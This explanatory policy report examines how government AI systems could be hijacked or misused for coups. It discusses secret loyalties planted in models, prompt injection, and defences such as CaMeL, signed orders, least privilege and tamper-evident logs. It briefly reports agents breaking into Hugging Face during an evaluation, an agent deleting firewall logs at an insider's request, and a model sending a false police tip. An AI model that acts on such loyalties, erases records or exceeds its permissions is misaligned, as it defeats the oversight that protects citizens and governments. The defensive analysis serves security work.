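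A hijacker could rig more tenders by altering a program than by recruiting people. The AKSHI investigation concerns 12 tenders, and prosecutors say the scheme needed a group of people who threatened their competitors. Any of those people or their victims could reveal it. Someone who altered the program that scored every tender in the country would need fewer accomplices and no threats. He would still need a way to profit, though, and prosecutors can follow money from a winning company whether a person or a program chose it.

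Good records are the stronger safeguard. A bribed official can hide his reasons, but a government can store what an AI system read, which version of the software ran, what instructions it had and what it produced. If the system ranked bids, the government can run the same bids again to see whether the ranking changes. Language models vary in their answers, so one different result would prove little, but a ranking that changed every time someone restored the original instructions would be strong evidence of tampering. Records could also expose an official who falsely blamed a hack.

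Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție* reports that Diella's activity can be audited, and Rama has promised that people will be able to check the new procurement process by hand. The reliability of both checks depends on who keeps the records. If AKSHI holds the only copy, a dishonest manager there could change both the decision and the evidence. An intruder could do the same with as much time inside the network as the 2022 hackers had.

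The Constitutional Court also requires that institutions be able to suspend an AI system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data. People would then have to do the system's work, so Albania would need to keep enough staff who can evaluate tenders without Diella, and enough counters where pensioners can apply in person.

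## Are outside attackers a greater danger than the people entitled to give orders?

An outside attacker could use a government's AI systems to cause confusion or even launch an attack that nobody authorised. But the people who command, build or run those systems are better placed to use them to take over the state and stay in power. They already have access, and soldiers and officials are used to obeying them. Checks against forged orders do little to stop a president who gives a genuine order to arrest the opposition. Using an AI system to carry out that order would be misuse rather than hijacking, but either could end democratic government.

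### Why a coup needs so many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power, usually by people who already hold some. In a military coup, officers overthrow the government. In an executive coup, the head of government gradually removes the limits on his own power until no court, parliament or election can stop him. Both kinds need thousands of people to cooperate, or at least not to resist.

Some of the people given an order may refuse it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him over the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon resigned the following August.

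The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains why soldiers who dislike a coup may still go along with it. He interviewed participants for 300 hours and collected data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains his theory that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer who picks the losing side may go to prison or die, so he tries to join whichever side he expects to win. Singh rejects the view that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or the more popular side, as in an election.

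To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer assigns a penalty of 10 to ending up on the losing side and a further penalty of 3 to joining a coup he disapproves of. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, his expected penalty is 10p for resisting and 10(1 − p) + 3 for joining. Joining has the lower penalty once p exceeds 0.65. The plotters therefore only have to convince him that they have about two chances in three of succeeding, without changing his opinion of the government. But if he considered betraying the constitution at least as bad as ending up on the losing side, no estimate of the coup's chances would persuade him to join.

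This is why coup plotters seize radio and television stations. In Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh stresses that a broadcast, unlike social media, lets each officer know that everyone else has heard the same thing at the same time. The plotters' claim also has to be believable, so they do better to announce that the senior generals support them than that the whole country does. The claim becomes more convincing if nobody objects.

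Singh told WNYC Studios, in *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that a coup has to look inevitable, so plotters should take the main stations and shut down the rest. The Turkish plotters of July 2016 failed to do this. They made a presenter on state television read their statement, but private channels stayed on air, and President Erdoğan appeared on one by video call. The coup had collapsed by morning.

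A false order or broadcast is therefore most likely to succeed if it reaches many people at once, it fits what they can see, and nobody with authority contradicts it before they act. An outsider who hijacked an army's message system could reach everyone at once, but he would also have to silence the real commanders, who would otherwise deny the order as soon as they heard of it. A commander who sent the same message himself would not deny it. Australian Outlook notes that Singh found a high correlation between the plotters' rank and their success.

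### What AI could change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without all this cooperation, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways in which AI would make a coup easier:

- **Loyal AI workforces.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A head of state often commands the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand obedience from their machines, and a war could excuse hurried testing.
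- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could plant a secret loyalty to himself in the AI systems that a state uses. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about a chief executive who has replaced his researchers with obedient AI. He could order it to plant a loyalty in the next generation of models, which would pass it on until it reached the army. No human employee would be involved who might report him.
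- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to use AI to seize power, because they are best placed to do it. A foreign spy might also plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, but would have to get past security staff who take orders from the chief executive. They do not estimate how many leaders would want to seize power, but they think the most plausible culprit would start with a more modest aim and take further opportunities as they arose.

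The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. The April 2025 paper described this as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five to ten years. AI's hacking ability already looks closer to that level, given the break-in at Hugging Face. But there is no public sign that any army could hold a capital city with robots alone.

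A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it, so a plotter would not need to control robots throughout the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson said it would be enough for 10% of the military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because doing nothing seems the safe choice when it is unclear whom a machine should obey.

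AI could also help a new ruler stay in power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler who could replace striking workers and reluctant officials with AI would have less need to give up power.

The prediction of exclusive access is easier to doubt. Davidson and colleagues argue that development is already concentrated, noting that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a well-known test of difficult science questions. But three competitors are very different from one, and the Pentagon's service offers models from three companies. They reply that rising costs, a government takeover or AI that speeds up AI research could leave one project far ahead, but they do not estimate how likely any of this is.

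The most convincing part of the argument does not require superhuman AI. Whenever a government gives an AI system work that an official could have refused to do, the chance of refusal disappears unless the designers build it into the system.

### Outsiders and insiders compared

The table compares a foreign intelligence service with two kinds of insider. The ratings are judgements, since there are no statistics on hijacked governments.

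| | Foreign intelligence service | Employee of a supplier or agency | Head of government or senior commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Must break in, or plant text that the system will read | Already has an account, and sometimes the model's weights | Can order others to provide it |
| Resources | Large, with years to prepare | Usually small | The state's own staff, money and computers |
| Chance of discovery | Low while it only watches, high once it gives orders | Depends on colleagues and on who keeps the logs | Others see the orders but may think them lawful; he may be able to block an inquiry |
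| Ability to hold power afterwards | Poor without local allies or an invasion | Poor | Good, if the security forces obey |

An outsider can stay hidden for a long time, as the intruders in Albania's networks did. He gives up much of that advantage when he uses the system to issue an order, because the person he impersonates can deny giving it. Calling a general to confirm an order exposes an outsider's forgery, but it doesn't help if the general is the plotter, because he will confirm the order.

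However, a foreign state may not want to govern. If it can confuse its neighbour's commanders for two days while its troops cross the border, the deception has worked even if it is discovered on the third. Foreign services also attack government networks all the time and seldom suffer much for it, whereas a leader whose coup fails can go to prison. Outsiders are therefore likely to make more attempts, though it would probably be harder to reverse a successful one by a leader.

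History also suggests that insiders are the ones who take power. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and there is no known case of outside hackers taking over a government. The comparison isn't quite fair, because few governments had computers worth hijacking for most of that period. The coups are also weak evidence about rich democracies. Inkstick's *When Putsch Comes to Shove Part I* discusses an article in which Singh identifies three things that made the countries hit by a recent series of coup attempts vulnerable: recent successful coups, low economic development, and a regime neither highly democratic nor highly authoritarian.

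A gradual executive coup is the more realistic danger for an established democracy. Davidson told Filan that Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders dismantled the limits on their power, and that Hungary had become increasingly autocratic. A leader attempting this could use AI in many ways that don't involve robot soldiers. For example, he could order an obedient system to search the tax records of every opposition donor, which would otherwise take many officials willing to keep quiet.

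### Insiders who pose as hackers

An insider can also make his own attack look like an outsider's. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the American network company Ubiquiti, used his administrator's access to copy gigabytes of its data. He also reduced how long the system kept some of its logs. While on the team responding to the theft, he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth almost $2 million. After FBI agents searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and told journalists that an unknown hacker had broken in. He had given himself away when the service hiding his internet address briefly failed. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years in prison.

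Sharp wanted money, but an official could use the same trick to move troops or cancel an election, and then help investigate the "attack". Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who cripples his own country's infrastructure with a cyberattack, lets a foreign power take the blame and claims emergency powers. In another of their scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell all its users at once that a coup already has broad support.

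That story applies Singh's theory but leaves out a difficulty. Each officer would read the advice on his own screen and might not know that his colleagues had read the same thing. The advice would work like a broadcast only if officers knew that everyone relied on the adviser, or compared its answers and found that they matched. It would be harder for advice to work this way if there were several independent advisers.

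A leader could instead hire outsiders. In June 1972, people working for Nixon's re-election campaign sent burglars to bug the Democratic Party's offices. Hiring them kept the president at a distance but created witnesses and a trail of payments, which led investigators back to the campaign. A leader with a capable AI agent would not need to hire anyone, so there would be fewer people to question.

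### Should AI agents refuse unlawful orders?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that an AI agent working for a government should be built to serve people loyally but refuse to break the law for them, and that its supplier should have to demonstrate this before the government uses it. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law for its boss whenever it expects to get away with it. They are mainly concerned with future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

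A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, but an AI agent has no money or freedom to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff acted on a false note, and the state may be immune.

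Training an AI agent to refuse unlawful orders is one of the few safeguards that could work against both outsiders and insiders, because it would apply no matter who gave the order. But a hijacker can deceive the agent. An agent trained never to fire on civilians might still do so if false sensor data and intelligence reports identified them as enemy soldiers. Prompt injection might also override the training.

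It is also hard to say how an agent should decide what is lawful. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the agent must not treat an act as legal just because a judge might take a bribe or the president might grant a pardon.

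A president intent on staying in power could try to decide for himself which orders AI agents must treat as lawful. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject one. If the agents had to accept the president's interpretation, they could not stop him by refusing illegal orders. Letting judges decide is also risky, because a single judge could then change the behaviour of every government agent in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of judges chosen at random. Davidson and colleagues warn that a committee to which all AI systems deferred could stage a coup itself. An enemy might also forge a ruling to make an army's agents refuse a lawful order to defend the country.

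Designers could avoid many of these problems by having agents refuse only clearly illegal orders and pass doubtful ones to a person. American military law similarly presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Such a rule might stop a massacre or the arrest of a parliament, but it would do less against a gradual executive coup, in which the leader's lawyers can defend each step.

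### Would refusal give suppliers a veto?

If an agent refuses an order and only its supplier can retrain it, the supplier has some control over what the government can do. Hegseth made this objection to Anthropic's limits on Claude. Davidson and colleagues, however, want suppliers to have some of this control, and favour contracts that let both the supplier and the government veto especially dangerous projects.

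In a partial reply, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws passed by a democracy have more legitimacy than values chosen by a company. An agent trained to follow the law would enforce the legislature's decisions instead of its supplier's preferences. But the supplier would still translate those laws into training, so outsiders would have to read the instructions and test the agent to make sure the supplier had not added rules of its own.

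A refusal also doesn't prevent people from carrying out the order themselves. If an AI agent refused to draft a deployment order that officers considered lawful, they could write it, and the supplier would have delayed the order, not vetoed it. This argument becomes weaker as governments dismiss the staff who could do the work. It is also weak when a ship's missile defences refuse to fire, because the crew may not have time to take over.

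The case for refusal is therefore stronger for slow, serious actions against a country's own people than for split-second defence. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on citizens at home. This rule is easier to apply than the whole law, though an attacker could still feed a weapon false information about where it is or who it is facing.

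O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that proving that agents obey the law would slow down governments' use of AI. They hope better-designed requirements can deal with this, but have not yet worked them out.

### When better security gives an insider more power

A government can keep out outside attackers by putting its AI systems on one network, buying them from one supplier and giving very few people access. But whoever controls the network, the supplier or those few people would have more power, and fewer colleagues would be able to notice or object if they misused it.

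Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They accept that a single national AI project could make models harder to steal, but they oppose one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They want outside auditors and legislators from all the major parties to have information about the most powerful systems, and in some cases access to them. Each additional person could catch a plotter, but a foreign service could also bribe or deceive that person.

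Using several suppliers has a similar drawback. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted any one supplier's military robots. An army with a single supplier has a 5% chance that all its robots are corrupted. If it has three suppliers and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one supplier's robots are corrupted rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, but the chance that all the army's robots are corrupted falls to 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

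Whether three suppliers make a coup less likely depends on what the uncorrupted robots would do. If they defended the government, a plotter who controlled a third of the force would probably lose. If they did nothing, that third might be enough, and dividing the contract would almost triple the risk of a coup. Davidson and colleagues also point out that several suppliers give little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their weapons.

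One proposed safeguard is an off-switch that would let people shut down autonomous weapons remotely during a coup. An enemy who gained control of it could disarm the country just before invading, and a president who controlled it could disarm the units that opposed him.

The conflict is smaller for measures that divide control without giving more people access. If two people from different departments have to approve every change to a model's weights, a spy needs to steal two accounts instead of one, and a chief executive needs an accomplice.

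## Which technical safeguards would limit a hijacking?

A government could use many technical safeguards, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a model's weights, but none of them makes hijacking impossible. The most dependable ones are designed on the assumption that someone will eventually hijack the model, and they use ordinary software to limit what it can then do. These limits help less when a hijacked model only gives false advice.

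### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a pessimistic assessment of prompt injection by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat the text as data.

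Language models do not separate instructions from data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed. Marking outside material as data lowers an attacker's chances, but blocking known phrases works poorly because attackers can endlessly reword them. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

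This argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof, and newer models resist hijacking better. But a government whose AI agents read thousands of documents a week must plan for the attacks that succeed. David C recommends assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use, and designing the system so that the worst outcome is tolerable.

### Keeping a stranger's text out of the plan

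CaMeL lets an agent read hostile text without the text controlling the agent's actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models, here called the planner and the reader, and an ordinary program that runs the plan.

Suppose an official tells the agent, "Find the depot's latest fuel request in my mail and send the delivery schedule to the officer who wrote it."

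1. The planner sees only the official's request. It writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the officer's address, opens the schedule and sends it.
2. The ordinary program, called an interpreter, runs these steps. The planner never sees the emails.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to the reader, which has no tools. The reader can return an address but cannot send anything or add a step to the plan.
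4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. It labels the address as coming from an email, and the schedule as open only to logistics staff.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the ministry's engineers have written. If the address belongs to an outsider, it blocks the message or asks the official.

If the email contains hidden instructions to delete the official's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the plan has no step that deletes files. If the instructions cause the reader to return the attacker's address, the check in step 5 stops the plan from sending the schedule there.

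Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office, bank and other services that CAISI used for its attacks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with the security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67%. The guarantee follows from how the interpreter works, so an attacker cannot break it just by rewording an attack. It is therefore stronger evidence of security than a low success rate for known attacks, provided that the interpreter has no flaws and the engineers wrote the right rules.

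An agent built this way processed nearly three times as much text as an ordinary one, and someone has to write and update its rules. If the rules are too strict, the interpreter will send officials so many permission requests that they approve everything out of habit. The agent also performs poorly when it has to read a document to find out what to do, as when an official says "do whatever the ambassador's letter asks".

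For a government, CaMeL's largest gap is that it protects actions but not the content of the text the reader produces. If an official asks for a summary of reports from the border, hidden text in one report can still distort the reader's summary. Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. CaMeL would therefore protect an agent that sends fuel schedules much better than one that advises a minister on whether an attack is coming.

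### Narrow permissions

A simpler safeguard is to give each agent only the permissions its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. The fullest official advice on applying this to AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

One of its hypothetical examples is a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

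With narrower permissions, the agent that compares bids could read only the bids for one tender and write only one draft. A separate program would make payments, and only on contracts that an official had approved. The attacker could still spoil the comparison but could not use the agent to pay himself.

ASD and its partners add that the system should check permissions before every action. In another of their examples, an agent checks permissions only once, at the start, and keeps relying on the result after an attacker has got in. Passwords and keys should expire when the job ends, and no agent should be able to extend its own permissions. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

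While an AI agent processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule David C relays from an online exchange between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. A ministry would not let a stranger who sends it a letter use its payment system, so an agent reading the letter should not have access to that system either.

Meta proposed a related rule in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent working without human supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

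- It reads material that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

This resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but covers any harmful action. A ministry could follow it by letting one agent read citizens' letters and case files and draft replies for a clerk to send.

An agent with only two of these properties can still be dangerous. For example, an attacker could make an agent that reads the public's messages and posts on a ministry's official account announce a false evacuation, even if the agent has no access to secret data. Dividing work between agents can also fail if one agent passes the hostile text to the next. It is safer to pass on only fixed fields, such as a date, an amount or a choice from a list, which ordinary software can check. But many letters do not fit fixed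 fields, so people have to handle them, which uses up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

Least privilege has a long record in ordinary computer security, but the five countries' agencies give no figures for how much harm it prevents with AI agents. The alleged Accenture case suggests the harder part is getting people to follow the rule when broad access is more convenient.

### An order the model cannot sign

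A digital signature lets software check that a particular person approved a particular text. It uses two linked numbers, called keys. An official keeps the private key secret, usually on a chip card, and anyone may have the public key. Suppose an AI agent has drafted an order that sends a battalion to an assembly area 40 kilometres from the border.

1. A separate device with its own screen shows the official the finished order. The agent has no access to this device.
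2. The official reads the order, inserts the card and enters a PIN.
3. The device computes a fingerprint of the order, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The card uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The key never leaves the card.
4. Verification software, which contains no language model, computes the fingerprint again from the order it received. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
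5. The software also checks that this official may give this kind of order, that the order has not expired and that nobody has used its serial number before. Otherwise an attacker could resend last month's genuine order.
6. If every check succeeds, the software releases the order. If one fails, it stops the order and alerts a person.

If *m* is the order and H(*m*) is its fingerprint, the card computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). The software accepts the order only if Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*) is true. If the agent changes 40 kilometres to 4 after the official has signed, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. Forging a signature with commonly used keys would take around 2¹²⁸ operations, far more than today's computers can perform.

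Requiring signed orders blocks every attack that ends with the model issuing an order by itself. A model corrupted by an injection, a backdoor or its supplier still cannot sign an order, because it never has the key. ASD and its partners recommend signatures for authorised commands. Armed forces already authenticate their orders, so the important step is to put the check immediately before the payment system or the weapon, in software that no AI agent can change.

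The equipment that carries out an order should also take its instructions directly from the order's signed fields, such as the unit, place and time. If another AI agent reads the signed order and decides what to do, an attacker can hijack that agent instead.

Signing takes time, and deputies need their own cards for when a minister is ill or unreachable. The cards can also have security flaws. In 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards after researchers discovered a weakness in how the chips generated keys.

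A signature does not show that the official understood the order or had good reasons for it. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Several people had to sign the transfer, and the thieves got them to do so by tampering with the website that showed them what they were signing. The software correctly accepted the signatures because they were genuine.

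A signing device that displays the order itself would make this trick harder, but a tired official could still miss one wrong number in 50 pages. If the general had signed his original request, the verification software could compare it with the final order and detect that 40 kilometres had become 4.

Comparing documents would not help if a hijacked adviser had deceived the general before he made his request. A second signature would help only if the second official had other sources of information.

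### Checking the model and its updates

Engineers can use the same mathematics to check a model's weights. The developer signs a fingerprint of the finished file, and the ministry recomputes the fingerprint when the file arrives and each time it loads the model. If anyone has altered even one of the billions of numbers, the fingerprints will differ. The check takes little computing time and detects edits or swaps made in transit or on a server. An administrator who controls the server might fake the result, so the check should run on equipment he cannot change. ASD and its partners also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code.

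A fingerprint cannot show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. In 2020 the American software company SolarWinds signed and distributed updates to its network management program in which Russian spies had hidden a backdoor. As many as 18,000 customers installed one of these updates, and their computers could verify the signature because it was real.

Catching earlier tampering would require the developer to keep records of how it made the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of the training data and its sources, along with tamper-proof logs of who did what on the developer's computers. Reese and colleagues also want buyers to check a model's origins, but they consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and ready-made models that developers build on. Such records make it easier to trace a poisoned document, but only after someone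 has found it by other means.

Staged updates limit how many offices a bad version can reach. A government might give a new model to 1% of its users for a week, then to 10%, and keep the old version ready so it can switch back. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing it to a small group first would probably have exposed the fault. Staging works less well against a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor set to activate on a date in November will behave normally through every stage in June. Staging also delays repairs, so a government needs a faster procedure for urgent ones.

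Isolating the network blocks remote changes and live commands, but staff then have to carry in and check every update. Isolation can also fail. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection, probably after arriving on a USB stick.

A government can also give the same task to models from different developers and have a person review it when their answers differ. If an attack fooled each of two models 2% of the time and the failures were independent, it would fool both 0.04% of the time. But in Gray Swan's competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. At those rates, an attack that fooled the first model 2% of the time would fool both about 0.9% to 1.6% of the time.

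In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Varied AI models could share faults in a similar way, but they probably give better protection against a backdoor planted at one company, unless the companies trained on the same poisoned web pages. The government also has to buy, test and update each model.

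### Records that an intruder cannot quietly change

A hijacker may try to erase the records that investigators need. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall's logs, and the agent does both. ASD and its partners recommend denying agents permission to write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

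An office can make its records tamper-evident by storing in each entry the fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later fingerprint. An intruder with enough access could do that, so the office should send its latest fingerprint every hour to an outside body, such as the national auditor, which need not see the records themselves. If AKSHI in Albania did this, a dishonest manager could still enter false information but could not secretly rewrite last month's records.

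The records should also come from more than one source. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a comment piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs from the system the agent acts on, such as the payment system, and checking the agent's own account against them. He notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. An office that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs left to investigate it with.

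Full records take a lot of storage, and they are a target because they may contain state secrets or citizens' medical details. They are useful only if someone examines them. David C advises watching for failed attempts to use a tool, since attackers usually have to refine their method before it works. Operators can also place decoys, such as a file that no legitimate task requires, and investigate whenever an agent opens one. Decoys produce few false alarms, which matters when real hijackings are rare. Governments can also use other AI systems to monitor agents and alert staff to suspicious behaviour.

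### Stopping the system and working without it

When someone raises an alarm, staff must be able to stop the agent quickly. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. An official who must first find a minister and get permission will be too late. The US cybersecurity agency CISA therefore advised organisations on 30 November to name in advance the people authorised to contain an attack, and to rehearse their response.

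To stop a hijacked agent, staff have to end the program, cancel the agent's keys, hold the orders it has already sent and keep a copy of its weights and memory for investigators. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that federal agencies recommend leaving the agent off until staff have tested the logs, the network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism. If staff restart it sooner, the same planted text may hijack it again within minutes.

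Officials will hesitate to switch off a system if nobody else can do its work. In December 2015 attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to operate the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because they still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them.

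A ministry needs a way to work without its AI system, such as printed contact lists, paper forms and officials who can write a movement order or evaluate a tender themselves. It should practise with the system switched off, because people lose skills they don't use. Keeping these staff is expensive and removes part of the saving that justified the system.

A fallback also protects against attacks other than hijacking. An attacker can flood an agency's public AI service with requests until the agency has used up the capacity it paid for. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the five countries' agencies advise critical infrastructure operators to keep manual procedures ready, and organisations generally to spread work across several suppliers.

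Shutting down an AI system is not always safe. Pausing a permit service for a day does limited harm, but a ship that loses its missile defences during an attack could be sunk. An enemy might fake a hijacking to get the system switched off. Designers have to decide for each task what the system should do when a hijacking is suspected, and test whether people can take over in the time available.

### Independent attack tests

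A government learns little about these safeguards from a supplier's assurances, so it should pay outsiders to attack the whole system. The new attacks CAISI's red team wrote are the best evidence that such testing finds weaknesses standard tests miss. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team or a certification body for AI in critical systems. Banerjee and Aarne go further and propose that American intelligence agencies try to break into AI developers' computers, with the developers' participation, while private companies try to poison the developers' models.

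Tests should also cover the people and procedures around the AI system. Testers could send a forged order, tamper with the screen where an official reads it, and measure how long the office takes to notice. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but cannot prove that none remain.

Tests also carry risks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. The October guidance from American agencies, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, allows AI systems to act as attackers in a test only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems.

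### What governments advise

The newest joint government guidance on AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (16 October 2026), contains ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though others may use them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes several that would also limit a hijacking. Operators should give agents few permissions, let them contact only approved network addresses, and assume that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

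However, NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the guidance for agents that misbehave without instruction. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes anything an agent does because an adversary directed it, including through prompt injection or a backdoor. The agencies may regard those cases as ordinary cyberattacks, for which they have other procedures. But when an agent starts copying secret files, nobody may know for hours whether an attacker is directing it, so staff need a single procedure for stopping the agent in either case.

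The May guidance is more useful to a government worried about hijacking, and more restrictive. ASD and its partners, including the Pentagon's National Security Agency, say that organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", though they acknowledge that agents already support critical work in defence. The Pentagon's battle-management project, Agent Network, is hard to describe as low-risk, even if its agents only advise.

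The following table compares how well the safeguards protect against prompt injection, corruption of the model before delivery, and access by the supplier. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, because nobody has tested them all together in a government.

| Safeguard | Prompt injection | Corruption before delivery | Supplier access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Stops outside text from choosing actions; summaries can still be false | Keeps triggers in outside documents away from the planner; a date can still be a trigger | Little help if the supplier runs the interpreter | Fewer completed tasks; rules to write and update |
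| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit what a changed model can do, if the government controls the permissions | Staff time; less automation |
| Signed orders | Stop forged orders but not deceived officials | Same | Same, if the government controls the keys and the verification software | Delay; cards and deputies |
| Verified weights | No effect | Reveal changes made after the developer signed, but not before | Reveal a secret replacement, if the government can run the check | Small |
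| Staged updates | Little effect | Expose visible faults but not a dormant backdoor | Limit how many offices a bad update reaches | Slower repairs |
| Isolated network | Blocks live commands and makes theft harder; planted text can still enter | No effect on a backdoor already in the model | Blocks remote changes and shutdown | Slow, manual updates |
| Varied models | Help somewhat, but many attacks work on several models | Help unless the models share poisoned data | Keep one supplier from controlling every answer | More models to buy and test |
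| Tamper-evident records | Help to trace the planted text | Help to trace when the behaviour began | Help if someone other than the supplier keeps them | Storage; sensitive data to protect |
| Shutdown and manual fallback | Limit how long a hijacking lasts once someone notices | Same | Keep work going if the supplier cuts off service | Trained staff and regular practice |
| Independent attack tests | Find weaknesses but cannot rule out others | Seldom find an unknown trigger | Can find remote connections and excessive access | Skilled testers; risk of accidents |

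## Which laws and institutions would stop an unauthorised order?

Most democracies have laws on who may send troops, award contracts or stop a pension. An order from anyone else is invalid, but someone still has to notice it and have the power to stop it in time. Many of these laws were written before today's AI systems existed, and they name the person who decides but seldom specify how much of the decision that person must make personally. The main American rules on human control of autonomous weapons are policies that a president or defence secretary can change alone.

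### Decisions reserved to people

Federal law lets the defence secretary exercise his powers only through "persons in, or organizations of" his department. An AI system is neither, so a court would probably not accept its output as the secretary's decision. But the law does not stop him from signing an order he has not read.

European data protection law comes closer to dealing with people who approve a machine's decisions without reading them. People in the EU generally have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that a machine makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits office whose staff approve whatever a model recommends. However, the right has exceptions, protects individuals rather than companies, and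 does not cover national security.

Since 2017, German authorities may fully automate an administrative decision only if a law allows it and the decision involves no discretion. A program can calculate a fee, but a person has to judge whether an applicant deserves an exception. Australia's social security law, by contrast, lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats their decisions as his or her own. If such a program were hijacked, its decisions could look legally valid until someone successfully challenged them.

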